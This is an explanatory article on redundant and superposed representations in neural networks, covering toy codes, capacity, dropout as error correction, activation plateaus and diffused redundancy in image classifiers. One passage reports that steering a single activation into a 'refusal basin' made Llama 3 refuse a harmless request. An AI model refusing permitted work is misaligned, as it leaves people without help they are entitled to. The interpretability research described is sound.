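# Redundant representations in neural networks: how they protect a concept from damage and make it hard to remove

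## Features, superposition and redundancy

A representation in a neural network is redundant when several parts of the network carry the same information, so the network can lose one of them and still keep the information. Redundancy can protect a network's behaviour from noise and damage, but it can also prevent engineers from making the network stop using a concept, such as the identity of a particular person. A common explanation, which conflates several ideas, traces redundancy to the way networks pack many features into few neurons.

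### The parts of a network

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights learned in training, then usually passes each result through a nonlinear function. The most common one, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry in the output is a neuron, and its value on a given input is its activation. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, each layer adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream, which all later layers take as input. Some layers consist of attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. The others, called MLP layers, process each position separately.

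A concept is a property that people can name, such as "is a place name". A feature is a property of the input that the network itself represents. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, treat each feature as a direction in activation space, meaning a fixed pattern of activity across the neurons of a layer. The layer's activations are then a sum of these patterns, each multiplied by the current value of its feature. A neuron that responds to a single feature is the special case where the pattern involves only that neuron. Most research on redundancy uses this view as a working assumption, although Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, list quantities in language models that lie along curves or need several dimensions.

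A detector is any neuron, direction, attention head or group of these that responds to a concept and can pass it on. Researchers look for detectors with three main tools. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a concept from a network's activations. Ablation replaces a component's output with zero, an average or a value from another input, to see what changes. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions, called latents, without labels and rewrites activations as a sum of a few of them. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but showing that the network uses it requires an intervention such as ablation.

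### The claim

Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues (2025) give the common explanation in *On the Incongruencies of Visual Explanations and Their Robustness*, a workshop paper about heatmaps that mark which parts of an image a classifier relied on. They argue that covering part of an image may leave the classifier's answer unchanged even though the computation has moved to other pathways, and that the heatmap is then misleading.

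They attribute this flexibility to polysemanticity, the tendency of a neuron to respond to several unrelated features, and superposition, the use of overlapping directions to represent more features than a layer has dimensions. They write that these "naturally lead to a form of conceptual redundancy", in which the network acquires several detectors for the same concept and can fall back on another when one fails. In their view, this redundancy helps the network resist small changes to its input and some adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input slightly, in a direction chosen to cause an error. But it also makes a concept hard to delete, a task they compare to taking one pigment out of blended paint, because disabling one detector leaves the others working.

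In their introduction, Buono and colleagues announce a proof that redundancy implies robustness, two new metrics, and tests on large image classifiers. The published text contains no proof, no formula for either metric and no numerical results. They describe the paper as a condensed account of three ongoing projects, so fuller versions may follow, but for now their claim is a hypothesis with a plausible explanation. The rest of that explanation depends on the inference that polysemanticity and superposition lead to spare detectors, and a few small examples are enough to put that inference in doubt.

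### Three small codes

The simplest way to encode two features, f₁ and f₂, in two neurons is to give each neuron one feature. Shi and colleagues rotate this code by 45°, so that feature 1 points along (0.71, 0.71) and feature 2 along (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons then respond to both features, which makes them polysemantic, but the two directions are still at right angles. Adding the two activations and multiplying by 0.71 therefore recovers f₁ exactly, without interference from f₂, so the code has no superposition. It also has no redundancy, because deleting neuron 1 leaves only 0.71 × (f₁ + f₂), which isn't enough to tell the two features apart.

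Neurons can become polysemantic even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Shi and colleagues describe work on small networks where this happened because random starting weights put several features on the same neuron and training left them there.

Superposition occurs when a network represents more features than it has dimensions. For example, the same two neurons could represent five features whose directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon. The overlap between two directions of length 1 is their dot product, which here is 0.31 for neighbouring corners and −0.81 for the others. If only feature 1 is active, with value 1, the readings along the five directions are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31, so a threshold just above 0.31 picks out the right feature. If features 1 and 3 are both active with value 1, the overlaps cause an error called interference.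 Features 1 and 3 each read 0.19, while feature 2, which lies between them and is inactive, reads 0.62.

Interference between features can be much weaker in wider layers. An m-dimensional space has room for only m directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with m. In a thousand dimensions, the cosine similarity between two random directions is typically about 0.03 in magnitude.

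The pentagon has no spare neuron. If the second neuron is deleted, features 2 and 5 produce identical activity in the first, as do features 3 and 4.

A code that copies one feature's value to three neurons is redundant, because if any two neurons are deleted, the third still gives the exact value. Each neuron responds to only one feature, and the feature's direction, (1, 1, 1), has no other direction to overlap with. The code is therefore redundant without either of the properties that Buono and colleagues use to explain redundancy.

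In a wide layer, spreading a feature across many neurons protects it from damage to any one of them. A feature whose direction spreads evenly over a thousand neurons loses only a thousandth of its squared length when one fails. Features in superposition cannot all line up with single neurons, so many of them are spread out, but a rotated code spreads its features just as well without superposition. Superposition also weakens the protection, because features with overlapping directions interfere with each other.

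### When training produces superposition

Elhage and colleagues built a network small enough to show where the crowding comes from. Its input x is a list of n feature values. Each value is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and is otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network squeezes x into a smaller number of dimensions, m, and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

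Column i of the matrix W, written wᵢ, is the direction of feature i, and b is a list of constants called biases. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, weighting each feature by its importance.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b), so the weights affect the output only through WᵀW. This interference matrix has a row and a column for each feature, and entry (i, j) is the dot product of wᵢ and wⱼ. The diagonal entries show how strongly each feature affects its own output, and the other entries show how much one feature interferes with another's output. For the pentagon, the diagonal entries are 1 and the others are either 0.31 or −0.81.

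Superposition never appears in the networks Elhage and colleagues train without a ReLU. With m dimensions, such a network stores the m most important features at right angles and drops the others, however sparse the data. With the ReLU, superposition depends on sparsity. A network with five features and two dimensions still stores only two features when every feature is active in every input. At 80% sparsity it stores four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stores all five, arranged as a pentagon.

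Two rare features can share one dimension with little error if they are stored in opposite directions. Shi and colleagues take two on-off features, each active with probability p, and store them as h = f₁ − f₂. ReLU(h) then returns feature 1 and ReLU(−h) returns feature 2, except when both are active, in which case h is zero and both appear absent. The expected squared error over the two features is 2p². Giving the dimension to one feature and always guessing zero for the other has an expected error of p. With p = 0.05, the errors are 0.005 and 0.05, and sharing gives the lower error whenever p is below one half. Sharing works here because the ReLU removes negative leakage without shrinking the real signals. A negative bias can also remove small positive leakage, but it shrinks the real signals too.

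In the same example, the best linear readout of the shared dimension recovers only half the variance of either feature, no matter how rare the two become, while the ReLU readout becomes nearly perfect as they get rarer. A linear probe can therefore do badly on a concept that the next layer recovers almost without error, so a probe's failure doesn't prove that the concept is gone.

Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" how far this applies beyond toy networks. They also suspected that overlapping directions make a network easier to attack, which is the opposite of what Buono and colleagues expect. More importantly for redundancy, nothing damages h during training, since no neurons fail and no noise is added, so a second copy of a feature would not help. The toy model therefore explains why features overlap, but not why a network would store spare copies of them.

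### What a copy costs

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measure how much room each feature gets. They define the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all features, including i itself. Capacity is 1 when a feature's direction is at right angles to every other, and it falls towards 0 as the overlaps grow. One can read it as the fraction of a dimension that the feature has to itself. In the rotated two-neuron code each feature has capacity 1. In the pentagon each has 1 / (1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²), or 0.4. Both codes add up to 2, the number of dimensions, and no code can exceed that total.

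Training divides this budget according to how much each feature would reduce the loss if it received a little more capacity. At the minimum of the loss, this reduction is the same for every feature that shares dimensions. A feature gets its own dimension if its reduction would still be larger than that at full capacity, and gets no capacity if its reduction would be smaller even at zero capacity. In the simplified network that Scherlis and colleagues solve exactly, features share dimensions only when their values have heavier tails than a normal distribution, as the values of rarely active features do.

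Under the formula, copying a feature to more neurons does not by itself use more capacity. A feature copied to three neurons is still one column of W, with capacity 1, and it leaves two of the layer's dimensions free. Two more features could use those dimensions, for example along (1, −1, 0) and (1, 1, −2), without interfering with the copied feature or with each other. But once those features are active, the three neurons hold mixtures instead of clean copies, and if one neuron fails, only two numbers remain from which to work out three values.

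To keep this protection, the layer has to hold fewer features than it otherwise could. If each neuron must be enough on its own to read the feature, three neurons can hold only one feature. If the layer only has to survive the loss of any one neuron, three neurons can hold two features. Neuron 1 carries f₁, neuron 2 carries f₂ and neuron 3 carries their sum. Any two of these neurons determine both features, provided the readout adjusts to the missing one. In general, a linear code on N neurons that must survive the loss of any k of them can hold at most N − k features that vary freely, because N − k numbers cannot determine more than N − k unknowns. Sparse features loosen this limit, as they do in the toy model, but redundancy still uses capacity that could hold other features.

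Whether the code with the sum in neuron 3 is in superposition depends on the definition. Shi and colleagues require only that directions overlap and that some readout recovers the features. This code meets both conditions, although it has more neurons than features and uses the extra one as a backup. Elhage and colleagues require more features than dimensions, so their definition excludes this code and distinguishes superposition from redundancy.

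A wide layer with few features to store can hold a redundant copy of a feature without displacing others. In a crowded layer, the copy displaces other features, most likely those that contribute least to the network's performance. Superposition is a sign of crowding, so it is a poor predictor of redundant copies.

### Measuring the crowding in real networks

Capacity requires the directions wᵢ, and nobody knows these in advance for a real network. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate the crowding with a sparse autoencoder instead. They run many inputs through the network, record how strongly each latent responds, and compute pᵢ, the share of latent i in the total activation of all latents. The entropy of these shares is H(p) = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, and the number of effective features is

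F = exp(H(p))

Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the number of neurons the layer would need to carry its features without interference. Dividing F by N, the number of neurons the layer has, gives a measure of superposition. When this ratio is above 1, features must share neurons.

Suppose a layer of two neurons yields four latents with activation shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The entropy is 1.28, so F is 3.6 and F/N is 1.8. With four equal shares, F would be 4. If one latent had 97% of the activation and the others had 1% each, F would drop to about 1.2.

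On 100 toy networks, where the true degree of superposition can be calculated from the weights, the estimate correlated with the true value at 0.94. Real networks vary widely. For one MLP layer of Pythia-70M, a small open language model, Bereska and colleagues report 5,600 effective features in the text and 10,000 in a figure caption, or roughly 11 and 20 per neuron. Transformers that reverse or sort short sequences never exceeded a ratio of 1. The reversal task needed about 12 effective features, and when the researchers reduced the network to fewer than 12 dimensions, its performance collapsed and no superposition appeared. They suspect that the features of such tasks are active too often to share dimensions, which agrees with the toy model.

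F is a rougher measure than its definition suggests. Two features at right angles, with activation shares of 0.9 and 0.1, need two neurons, but F is only 1.4 because it gives less weight to features the network rarely uses. A network can therefore have some superposition even when its ratio is below 1. F also depends on the size of the autoencoder's dictionary and the strength of its sparsity penalty, so Bereska and colleagues recommend comparing networks only under identical settings.

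A larger limitation is that the measure cannot detect redundancy. A feature copied to three neurons is one direction, and an ideal autoencoder would represent it with one latent. The number of effective features, F, would be 1 and its ratio to the number of neurons one third, exactly as if two of the neurons were idle. This limits what can be concluded from the paper most relevant to how much capacity copies use. Bereska and colleagues found that in small networks, dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, cut the number of effective features by up to half. They propose that copies had taken up the room, but finding the copies takes probes and ablations on separate parts of the network.

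## How spreading a concept over many neurons protects it from noise

A second copy of a feature takes up capacity that other features could use, so it is useful only if something damages the signal in the network. The damage can come from dropout during training, rounding in low-precision arithmetic, or interference between features. How much the copies help depends mainly on whether damage to one neuron is independent of damage to the others.

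### Averaging independent noise

Suppose n neurons all carry the same value z, and each adds an error eᵢ of its own, with mean zero and standard deviation s. The next layer can average them by giving each a weight of 1/n:

(1/n) Σ (z + eᵢ) = z + (1/n) Σ eᵢ

If n neurons have independent errors, each with standard deviation s, the sum of the errors has variance ns². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², so the average error has variance s²/n and standard deviation s/√n. Halving the noise therefore takes four times as many neurons, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many.

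The gain from averaging shrinks quickly when the errors are correlated. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of the average is s²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n), which never falls below ρs². With a correlation of only 0.1, a hundred neurons reduce the noise to 0.33s, about the same as nine independent neurons would, instead of 0.1s. An error that enters before the signal splits, such as blur in a photograph, affects every copy in the same way, so averaging doesn't reduce it.

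The calculation also assumes that every neuron carries z at full strength. A hundred full copies make an activation vector ten times as long as one copy would. If the network instead spreads a feature of fixed length over a hundred neurons, each carries only z/10 but still adds noise of s. The best readout multiplies each neuron's activation by 1/10 and adds up the results, which gives z plus noise of s, the same as a single neuron. Spreading a feature out therefore does not by itself protect it from noise that is equally strong in every neuron.

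Spreading a feature over n neurons protects it from the loss of some of them. If each neuron fails independently with probability D, the surviving share of the signal has mean 1 − D and standard deviation √(D(1 − D)/n), whether the neurons hold full copies or fractions. With D = 0.2, the standard deviation is 0.4 for one neuron, 0.2 for four and 0.04 for a hundred. The next layer can correct for the constant factor of 0.8, so only the variation does harm.

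*An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) reports a square-root law of this kind in trained networks. The experiment kept a random subset of the neurons in the last hidden layer of a wide network, set the others to zero and measured the test error. Once the subset was large enough, the error fell in proportion to 1/√w, where w is the number of neurons kept, and the subset performed about as well as a whole network of that width. The proposed explanation is that each large subset holds the information of the full layer plus statistically independent noise. The matching exponent supports this explanation but doesn't prove it, because test error differs from the noise in an average. The result also comes from the final layers of wide networks, which are the most likely to have room for copies.

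### Dropout as a noisy channel

Copying is the simplest way to survive the loss of neurons, but it is wasteful. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, use information theory to work out how much a network could save with a better code. They treat a layer as a communication channel whose capacity, C, is the most information it can carry reliably. (Scherlis and colleagues use the same word for a feature's share of a layer's dimensions, which is a different quantity.) Dropout silences a random fraction D of the neurons in each layer. In a dense code, no neuron repeats anything that the others carry, so every layer loses a fraction D of the information that is left. After N layers, about

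C(1 − D)ᴺ

remains. A network with an error-correcting code can restore the missing values after each layer, before dropout strikes again, and so keeps about

C(1 − D)

however deep it is. With D = 0.2 and N = 10, the dense code keeps 0.8¹⁰, or about 11% of C, while the error-correcting code keeps 80%.

The three neurons that carry f₁, f₂ and f₁ + f₂ form a small error-correcting code. Both features survive a layer if no more than one of the three neurons fails, which happens 90% of the time at 20% dropout. Without the third neuron, both of the others have to survive, and the probability drops to 64%. With repairs after each layer, both features survive ten layers 33% of the time with the third neuron and 1% of the time without it.

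Larger codes come closer to the theoretical limit because the proportion of neurons dropped varies less from one pass to the next. A layer of 1,000 neurons loses about 200 of them at this dropout rate and very rarely more than 250. A linear code that survives any 250 losses can hold 750 features. It would use a quarter of the layer's capacity for redundancy and fail in fewer than one pass in ten thousand.

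Marshall and Kirchner prove their capacity result for one layer of dropout. They show that the layer can carry nearly C(1 − D) by using a code that avoids the value zero, so that a zero always marks a silenced neuron. A neuron with 256 possible values then has 255 usable ones and carries 7.994 bits instead of 8, and this loss approaches zero as precision grows. They show that no code can exceed C(1 − D) by comparing dropout with an erasure channel, a standard model in which some symbols go missing and the receiver can see which ones. The erasure channel has capacity C(1 − D), and replacing each missing symbol with a zero turns it into a dropout layer, so the dropout layer cannot have a higher capacity.

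Real networks may fall well short of this limit. A ReLU neuron outputs zero when it is inactive, so the next layer receives the same zero whether the neuron was inactive or dropped out. Extending the argument from one layer to N layers also assumes that the weights between two rounds of dropout can decode and re-encode the signal, which the theorem does not establish. As a partial check, Marshall and Kirchner trained a very deep network to preserve information under dropout and estimated how much information about the input remained at each layer. After training, the information no longer decayed exponentially with depth, so the network had learned some form of error correction, at least in this simple task.

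They call the code that recovers from dropout "polysemantic" and one that does not "superposition". In their polysemantic code, each input has its own pattern of activity, and the patterns overlap on the same neurons. Their superposition code is a subtype in which inputs and patterns no longer match one to one. They expect this when a layer has to encode more features than it has neurons. In the more common usage, a code can have polysemantic neurons and no redundancy, like the rotated two-neuron code. In those terms, their result is that redundancy protects information from dropout, and that a layer which packs in as many features as it can lacks this protection.

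The difference in vocabulary can mislead readers of later work. *Polysemantic Dropout* (2025), a paper about recognising inputs outside a specialised language model's field, cites Marshall and Kirchner for the view that polysemantic codes favour redundancy and so withstand dropout. It also hypothesises that superposition causes polysemanticity. Together, these statements seem to support Buono and colleagues' inference that superposition leads to spare detectors, but in Marshall and Kirchner's comparison, dropout corrupts the superposition code. They also describe the causation in the opposite order, with noise during training favouring redundancy and redundancy making neurons polysemantic.

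### Looking for redundancy in the spectrum

To test for redundancy in trained networks, Marshall and Kirchner record a layer's activations on many inputs and compute their covariance matrix, which shows how strongly each pair of neurons varies together. The eigenvalues of this matrix are the variances along the layer's principal directions. If neurons repeat each other, a few directions account for nearly all of the variance and the eigenvalues fall steeply. For two neurons with independent values of variance 1, the eigenvalues are 1 and 1. If both neurons carry the same value, the eigenvalues are 2 and 0. The code with f₁ + f₂ in its third neuron has eigenvalues 3, 1 and 0, and the zero corresponds to its one spare neuron.

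In practice, the k-th largest eigenvalue is roughly proportional to k raised to a negative power, α, and a more negative α suggests more redundancy. In an image autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures and rebuilds them, α was just below −1 in the early layers, rose above −1 in the middle and fell below it again near the end. More dropout in training generally made α more negative. In the later layers, heavy dropout also produced a step in the spectrum, as an error-correcting code would, but the step was too blurred for a purely linear code. In GPT-2 XL, an early language model, α stayed above −1 in every layer, which suggests a less redundant code by this test.

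A steep spectrum can have other causes. Natural images have an exponent of about −1 before any network processes them. Idle neurons can also make a spectrum steep. A layer with one working neuron and two idle ones has eigenvalues 1, 0 and 0, which is as steep as the 3, 0 and 0 of a layer that copies one feature to three neurons. The comparison between dropout rates is better evidence than any single spectrum, because the data and architecture stayed the same while the amount of noise changed.

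### What dropout does to the number of features

Bereska and colleagues found that dropout reduced the number of effective features by up to half in small networks trained on three sparse parity tasks. In each task, the network had to determine whether the number of ones among four particular input bits was odd or even. The hidden layers had 16, 32, 64 or 128 neurons, and the dropout rate ranged from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1.

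The number of effective features fell steadily as dropout increased, sharply in narrow networks and more gently in wide ones. Bereska and colleagues had thought the number might rise instead, since Marshall and Kirchner link dropout to polysemantic neurons and many people treat polysemanticity as a sign of superposition. They conclude that polysemanticity and superposition must be different things. They think the network drops its less essential features to make room for copies of the others. The effect of width fits this explanation, because a wide layer has room for copies without dropping anything.

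This is an interpretation, since the experiment did not count copies. Accuracy also fell as dropout increased, so the networks may never have learned some of the missing features. In the parity task, getting even one of the four bits wrong reverses the answer. To separate the two explanations, researchers could compare networks with equal accuracy and silence groups of neurons to see how many each feature can lose. Even without that test, the result fits poorly with the idea that superposition makes networks resistant to noise, because the networks trained with the most noise had the least superposition.

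### Why computing in superposition needs error correction

Most networks run without dropout once training is over, but a layer in superposition still has a source of noise in its own features. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, give a lower bound on it. Suppose d dimensions hold F features, with F greater than d, and a linear readout returns 1 for each feature whose value is 1. The mean squared interference between pairs of features is then at least

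(F − d) / (d(F − 1))

For five features in two dimensions, the bound is 0.375, exactly the pentagon's value. For 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, it is 0.0009, equivalent to a typical overlap of 0.03. Borobia and colleagues generated random directions that came within 0.05% of the bound, so a better arrangement could hardly reduce the average further.

An overlap of 0.03 is harmless on its own, but many features can be active at once. If 20 other features are active and their contributions have random signs, they add up to an error of about 0.03 × √20, or 0.13. For a feature that is either 0 or 1, a threshold at 0.5 still gives the right answer nearly every time.

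Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, study networks that compute with such features as well as store them. Their main example computes the logical AND of every pair of on-off features when only a few features are active at a time. With one neuron per pair, 1,000 features would require 499,500 neurons. Their method instead connects each neuron to a random subset of the features and gives it a bias of −1, so that it becomes active only when at least two features in its subset are active. To read the AND of features 1 and 2, the next layer averages all the neurons whose subsets contain both. Another active feature disturbs only the few of these neurons that are also connected to it, so the average stays close to the right answer.

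The number of neurons required is proportional to 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error, apart from factors that grow slowly with m. Halving the error therefore takes about four times as many neurons, as it does with independent noise. Hänni and colleagues also prove that a wide enough layer with random weights already allows such a readout for every pair, so training would not have to create the scheme from scratch.

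This construction provides some of the theoretical support that Buono and colleagues' paper lacks. Each pair relies on many neurons, which it shares with many other pairs, and losing one neuron from a group shifts the average only slightly. A network that computes in superposition can therefore have redundancy too. But the repetition serves to limit the interference that sharing causes, so only part of its benefit is left to protect the network from other damage.

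Averaging alone is not enough in a deep network, because each layer passes its remaining errors on to the next. If every layer adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the total reaches 0.5 after 25 layers, which is half the distance between off and on. The network needs a step that pushes readings back to 0 or 1. For a single feature, two neurons are enough:

g(x) = ReLU(2x − 0.5) − ReLU(2x − 1.5)

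This function returns exactly 0 for any x up to 0.25 and 1 for any x from 0.75 upwards, so it removes every error smaller than a quarter. When features outnumber neurons, the network can't dedicate two neurons to each feature. Hänni and colleagues design error-correction layers for this case, and show that these layers let a network d neurons wide run logic circuits that are about d^1.5 wide and very many layers deep.

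This kind of correction works because the feature takes only the values 0 and 1, so a reading of 0.1 must be an error. It doesn't require copies of the feature. Coding theorists would still call this redundancy, since most patterns of activity never occur without errors. But if someone removes the feature's direction, the network has no other direction that carries the feature. A network can therefore be highly resistant to noise and still have only one detector for a concept.

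### Activation plateaus in language models

A network that corrects errors in this way should dampen small disturbances in most directions but still respond to changes along its features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this prediction on six open language models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters. They rotated an activation in the residual stream at an early layer towards a chosen direction, keeping its length fixed, and measured how far the activation near the end of the network moved. It barely moved for small angles, but beyond a certain angle the effect grew quickly. Researchers call the range of angles with little effect an activation plateau.

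The test compares two directions with mixtures of the two. Both are first scaled so that a push of size 1 along either direction alone is just enough to leave the plateau. If a combined push of x along one and y along the other is also just enough, the two amounts should satisfy

xᵖ + yᵖ = 1

for some exponent p, which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim estimate from many different mixtures. If the network responds only to the overall size of the push, p is 2, and an equal mixture leaves the plateau at the same total size as either direction alone. If p is larger, the mixture has to go further: 12% further when p is 3, and at most 41% further, when each direction has a completely separate threshold. An exponent above 2 therefore means that the network is more sensitive to the two pure directions than to blends of them.

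The value 2 matters because a network in superposition has more features than dimensions, and it has to respond more strongly to each feature than to any blend of them. When p is 2, sensitivity is a quadratic function of the push, with at most d distinct sensitivities (its eigenvalues) in a space of d dimensions. If these are all equal, the network is equally sensitive in every direction. If they differ, some blends of the most sensitive features produce a stronger response than the least sensitive feature does. A quadratic response therefore cannot favour every feature over every blend, but an exponent above 2 removes this obstacle.

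Nobody knows a language model's true features, so Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used three kinds of candidates. Contrastive directions are average differences between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". The second kind came from a sparse autoencoder, and the third from MELBO, an automatic search for the directions with the largest effect on later layers. These are the results for Gemma-2-9B:

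| Directions | Mean p | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 |
| Sparse autoencoder latents | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 |
| MELBO | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 |
| Differences between unrelated prompts | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 |

The differences between unrelated prompts are the strictest control, because they are built like the contrastive directions except that the prompts in each pair have no concept in common. For contrastive directions, the mean stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 across six models and a range of changes to the method. The mean fell towards 2 as the researchers rotated the directions away from the original concepts.

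The effect is consistent but small. With p at 2.42, an equal mixture has to go only about 6% further than a pure direction. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the true exponent is probably higher, because their candidates only approximate the model's features. In a toy network built to remove noise, where the features are known, p was between 3 and 3.4 for the true directions and between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. They do not rely much on the exact values, since the toy network differs from a language model in many ways. They also report that some directions found by searching for the highest p did not otherwise behave like features, so a high exponent alone does not identify a feature.

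Error correction would explain these results, but the later layers might instead pull activations back towards the region that ordinary text produces, without treating individual features separately. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, found evidence of such a pull in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models. They compared natural activations with synthetic ones that had the same mean and covariance. Over the next few layers, natural activations usually grew somewhat in length, while synthetic ones often shrank. At the best layer of each model, this difference separated the two kinds with a score between 0.965 and 0.997, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After more layers, the synthetic activations began to grow like natural ones, as they would if the network were gradually correcting them.

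The pull leads to separate basins rather than a single point. Finlayson and colleagues found that natural activations sit in these basins, where nearby activations stay close together, and that the layers stretch apart the zones between them. Small amounts of noise leave an activation in its basin, but a larger push can move it into the wrong basin, where the same dynamics keep it. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, activations from refusals and compliant answers lay in different basins, and moving the activation at a single text position into the refusal basin made the model refuse a harmless request.

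Neither study shows how many neurons or directions carry a concept. A plateau reflects how later layers respond to a disturbance, and it could appear even if a single well-protected direction carried the concept.

### Random noise and chosen noise

Averaging and error correction protect against typical noise, but they can fail against noise that an adversary chooses. *Two Geometries of Computation in Superposition* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two cases for a layer that stores m on-off features along random directions, with k of them active, and computes the AND of every pair. If the active features are chosen at random, a width proportional to k log m is enough to make every output correct with high probability. If an adversary can choose them after seeing the directions, and m is very large compared with k, the required width is proportional to k² log m.

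The extra factor of k arises because random contributions partly cancel, whereas an adversary can choose contributions that add up. With a million features, 100 of them active, in 10,000 dimensions, the interference in the reading of one inactive feature is typically about √(100/10,000), or 0.1, well below a threshold of 0.5. An adversary who activates the 100 features whose directions align best with that reading can raise the interference to about 4.

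Someone who can alter the stored activations directly needs to change even less. The activation vector in this example has a length of about 10, and Li and colleagues show that a change of length around 1 is enough to flip an output if it points along the direction the output reads. A random change of the same length would typically move that output's reading by only about 0.01.

Plain copies have the same weakness. Independent errors of size s shift the average of a hundred neurons by about s/10, but errors of size s that all point in the same direction shift it by the full s. Adversarial attacks search for this kind of coordinated error.

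## How many detectors a trained network has for one concept

Redundant detectors protect a concept from damage only to the extent that they fail independently, and they make it harder to remove only if someone editing the network has to find each one. Both effects depend on how many separate detectors a trained network has for the concept. Researchers have looked for them in whole layers, in groups of neurons linked to single facts, and in the latents of sparse autoencoders. Several of the results are weaker evidence of redundancy than they first appear.

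### Random subsets of a layer

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, studied image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained linear probes to classify images from other collections, using the activity of randomly chosen neurons in the last hidden layer. One of the networks was ResNet50, a widely used classifier with 2,048 neurons in that layer. On CIFAR10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, a probe on a random 20% of these neurons came within 5% of the accuracy of a probe on the full layer.

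They call this property diffused redundancy and measure it as

DR = 1 − f/N

Here N is the number of neurons in the layer, and f is the smallest number of randomly chosen neurons that, on average, reaches a set fraction of the full layer's accuracy. A DR of 0.9 means that a random tenth of the neurons is enough. A layer has too many subsets to test them all, so Nanda and colleagues drew five at random for each size they tried. Accuracy varied little between subsets of the same size, which is why they call the redundancy diffused. If a few neurons held most of the information, subsets that missed them would do much worse.

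These are the shares of neurons that six ImageNet classifiers could lose while the probe kept 90% of the full layer's accuracy. The first two are vision transformers, and the others are convolutional networks.

| Network | Neurons in layer | CIFAR10 | Pets | CIFAR100 | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 | 384 | 70% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| ViT S-32 | 384 | 70% | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| ResNet18 | 512 | 80% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
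| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 90% | 90% | 50% | 20% |
| WideResNet50-2 | 2,048 | 95% | 95% | 80% | 50% |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 95% | 95% | 80% | 80% |

The result depends heavily on the task. ResNet50 needs a tenth of its neurons for CIFAR10 but four fifths for Flowers. Telling more classes apart probably takes more dimensions, and CIFAR10 has ten classes and Pets has 37, while CIFAR100 and Flowers have about a hundred each. For CIFAR10, every network in the table needs between about 100 and 200 neurons, although the layers range from 384 to 4,096. The wider layers score higher on that task mainly because they have more neurons left over.

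Nanda and colleagues tested the effect of width directly by comparing ResNet50 with versions trained with a narrower last hidden layer. Narrower layers had less redundancy, and a layer of only eight neurons needed nearly all of them on every task. This agrees with the capacity argument and fits poorly with the idea that superposition produces the spare neurons.

Nanda and colleagues trained versions of ResNet50 with dropout rates from 0.1 to 0.8, and another with a penalty on correlated neurons, and the redundancy hardly changed. Bereska and colleagues suspected that dropout had created copies in their much narrower networks. The ResNet50 result doesn't support that explanation, though a layer of 2,048 neurons may have so much spare capacity that dropout adds little redundancy.

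A ResNet50 trained adversarially could lose far more neurons than the standard version before its accuracy fell. A random 10% of its neurons also scored above 0.9 on a measure of how similarly two sets of neurons arrange the same images, where 1 is a perfect match. Redundancy and resistance to attack can therefore occur together, but this comparison doesn't show that one causes the other, because adversarial training also changes which features a network learns.

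### What a new probe can show

Nanda and colleagues train a new probe for every subset, so their results show that a subset contains the information, but not that the rest of the network could use it.

Suppose a layer of 2,000 neurons carries 100 features along random directions at right angles to each other. Any 100 neurons give 100 equations for the 100 unknown values, so a new probe trained on them can recover every feature exactly if there is no noise. The layer has a DR of 0.95, even though no neuron represents a single feature by itself.

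The next layer, however, has fixed weights. If a random 80% of the neurons output zero, its reading of a feature with value 1 drops to about 0.2. The other 99 features also no longer cancel out, and if they are all active at a similar strength, they add a typical error of 0.09. Multiplying the reading by five corrects the signal but raises the error to 0.45. A new probe can therefore read the feature from the damaged layer as well as before, even though the network's own next layer reads it much less accurately.

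ResNet50 seems to spread its information in a similar way. A probe on a random subset of more than about 20% of the neurons did roughly as well as a probe on the same number of leading principal components, the directions along which the layer's activity varies most. A random subset of that size apparently captures most of the variation that the same number of dimensions can hold, which it can do without any neuron repeating another. The choice of neurons as the units still matters, because Nanda and colleagues found that a probe did significantly worse on random sums of all the neurons than on the same number of randomly chosen single neurons.

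An average over all classes can also hide differences between concepts. As Nanda and colleagues removed neurons, most of the lost accuracy came from a few classes, while accuracy on the others fell little. A layer can therefore be highly redundant on average and still give a particular concept little protection.

### Neurons that can replace each other

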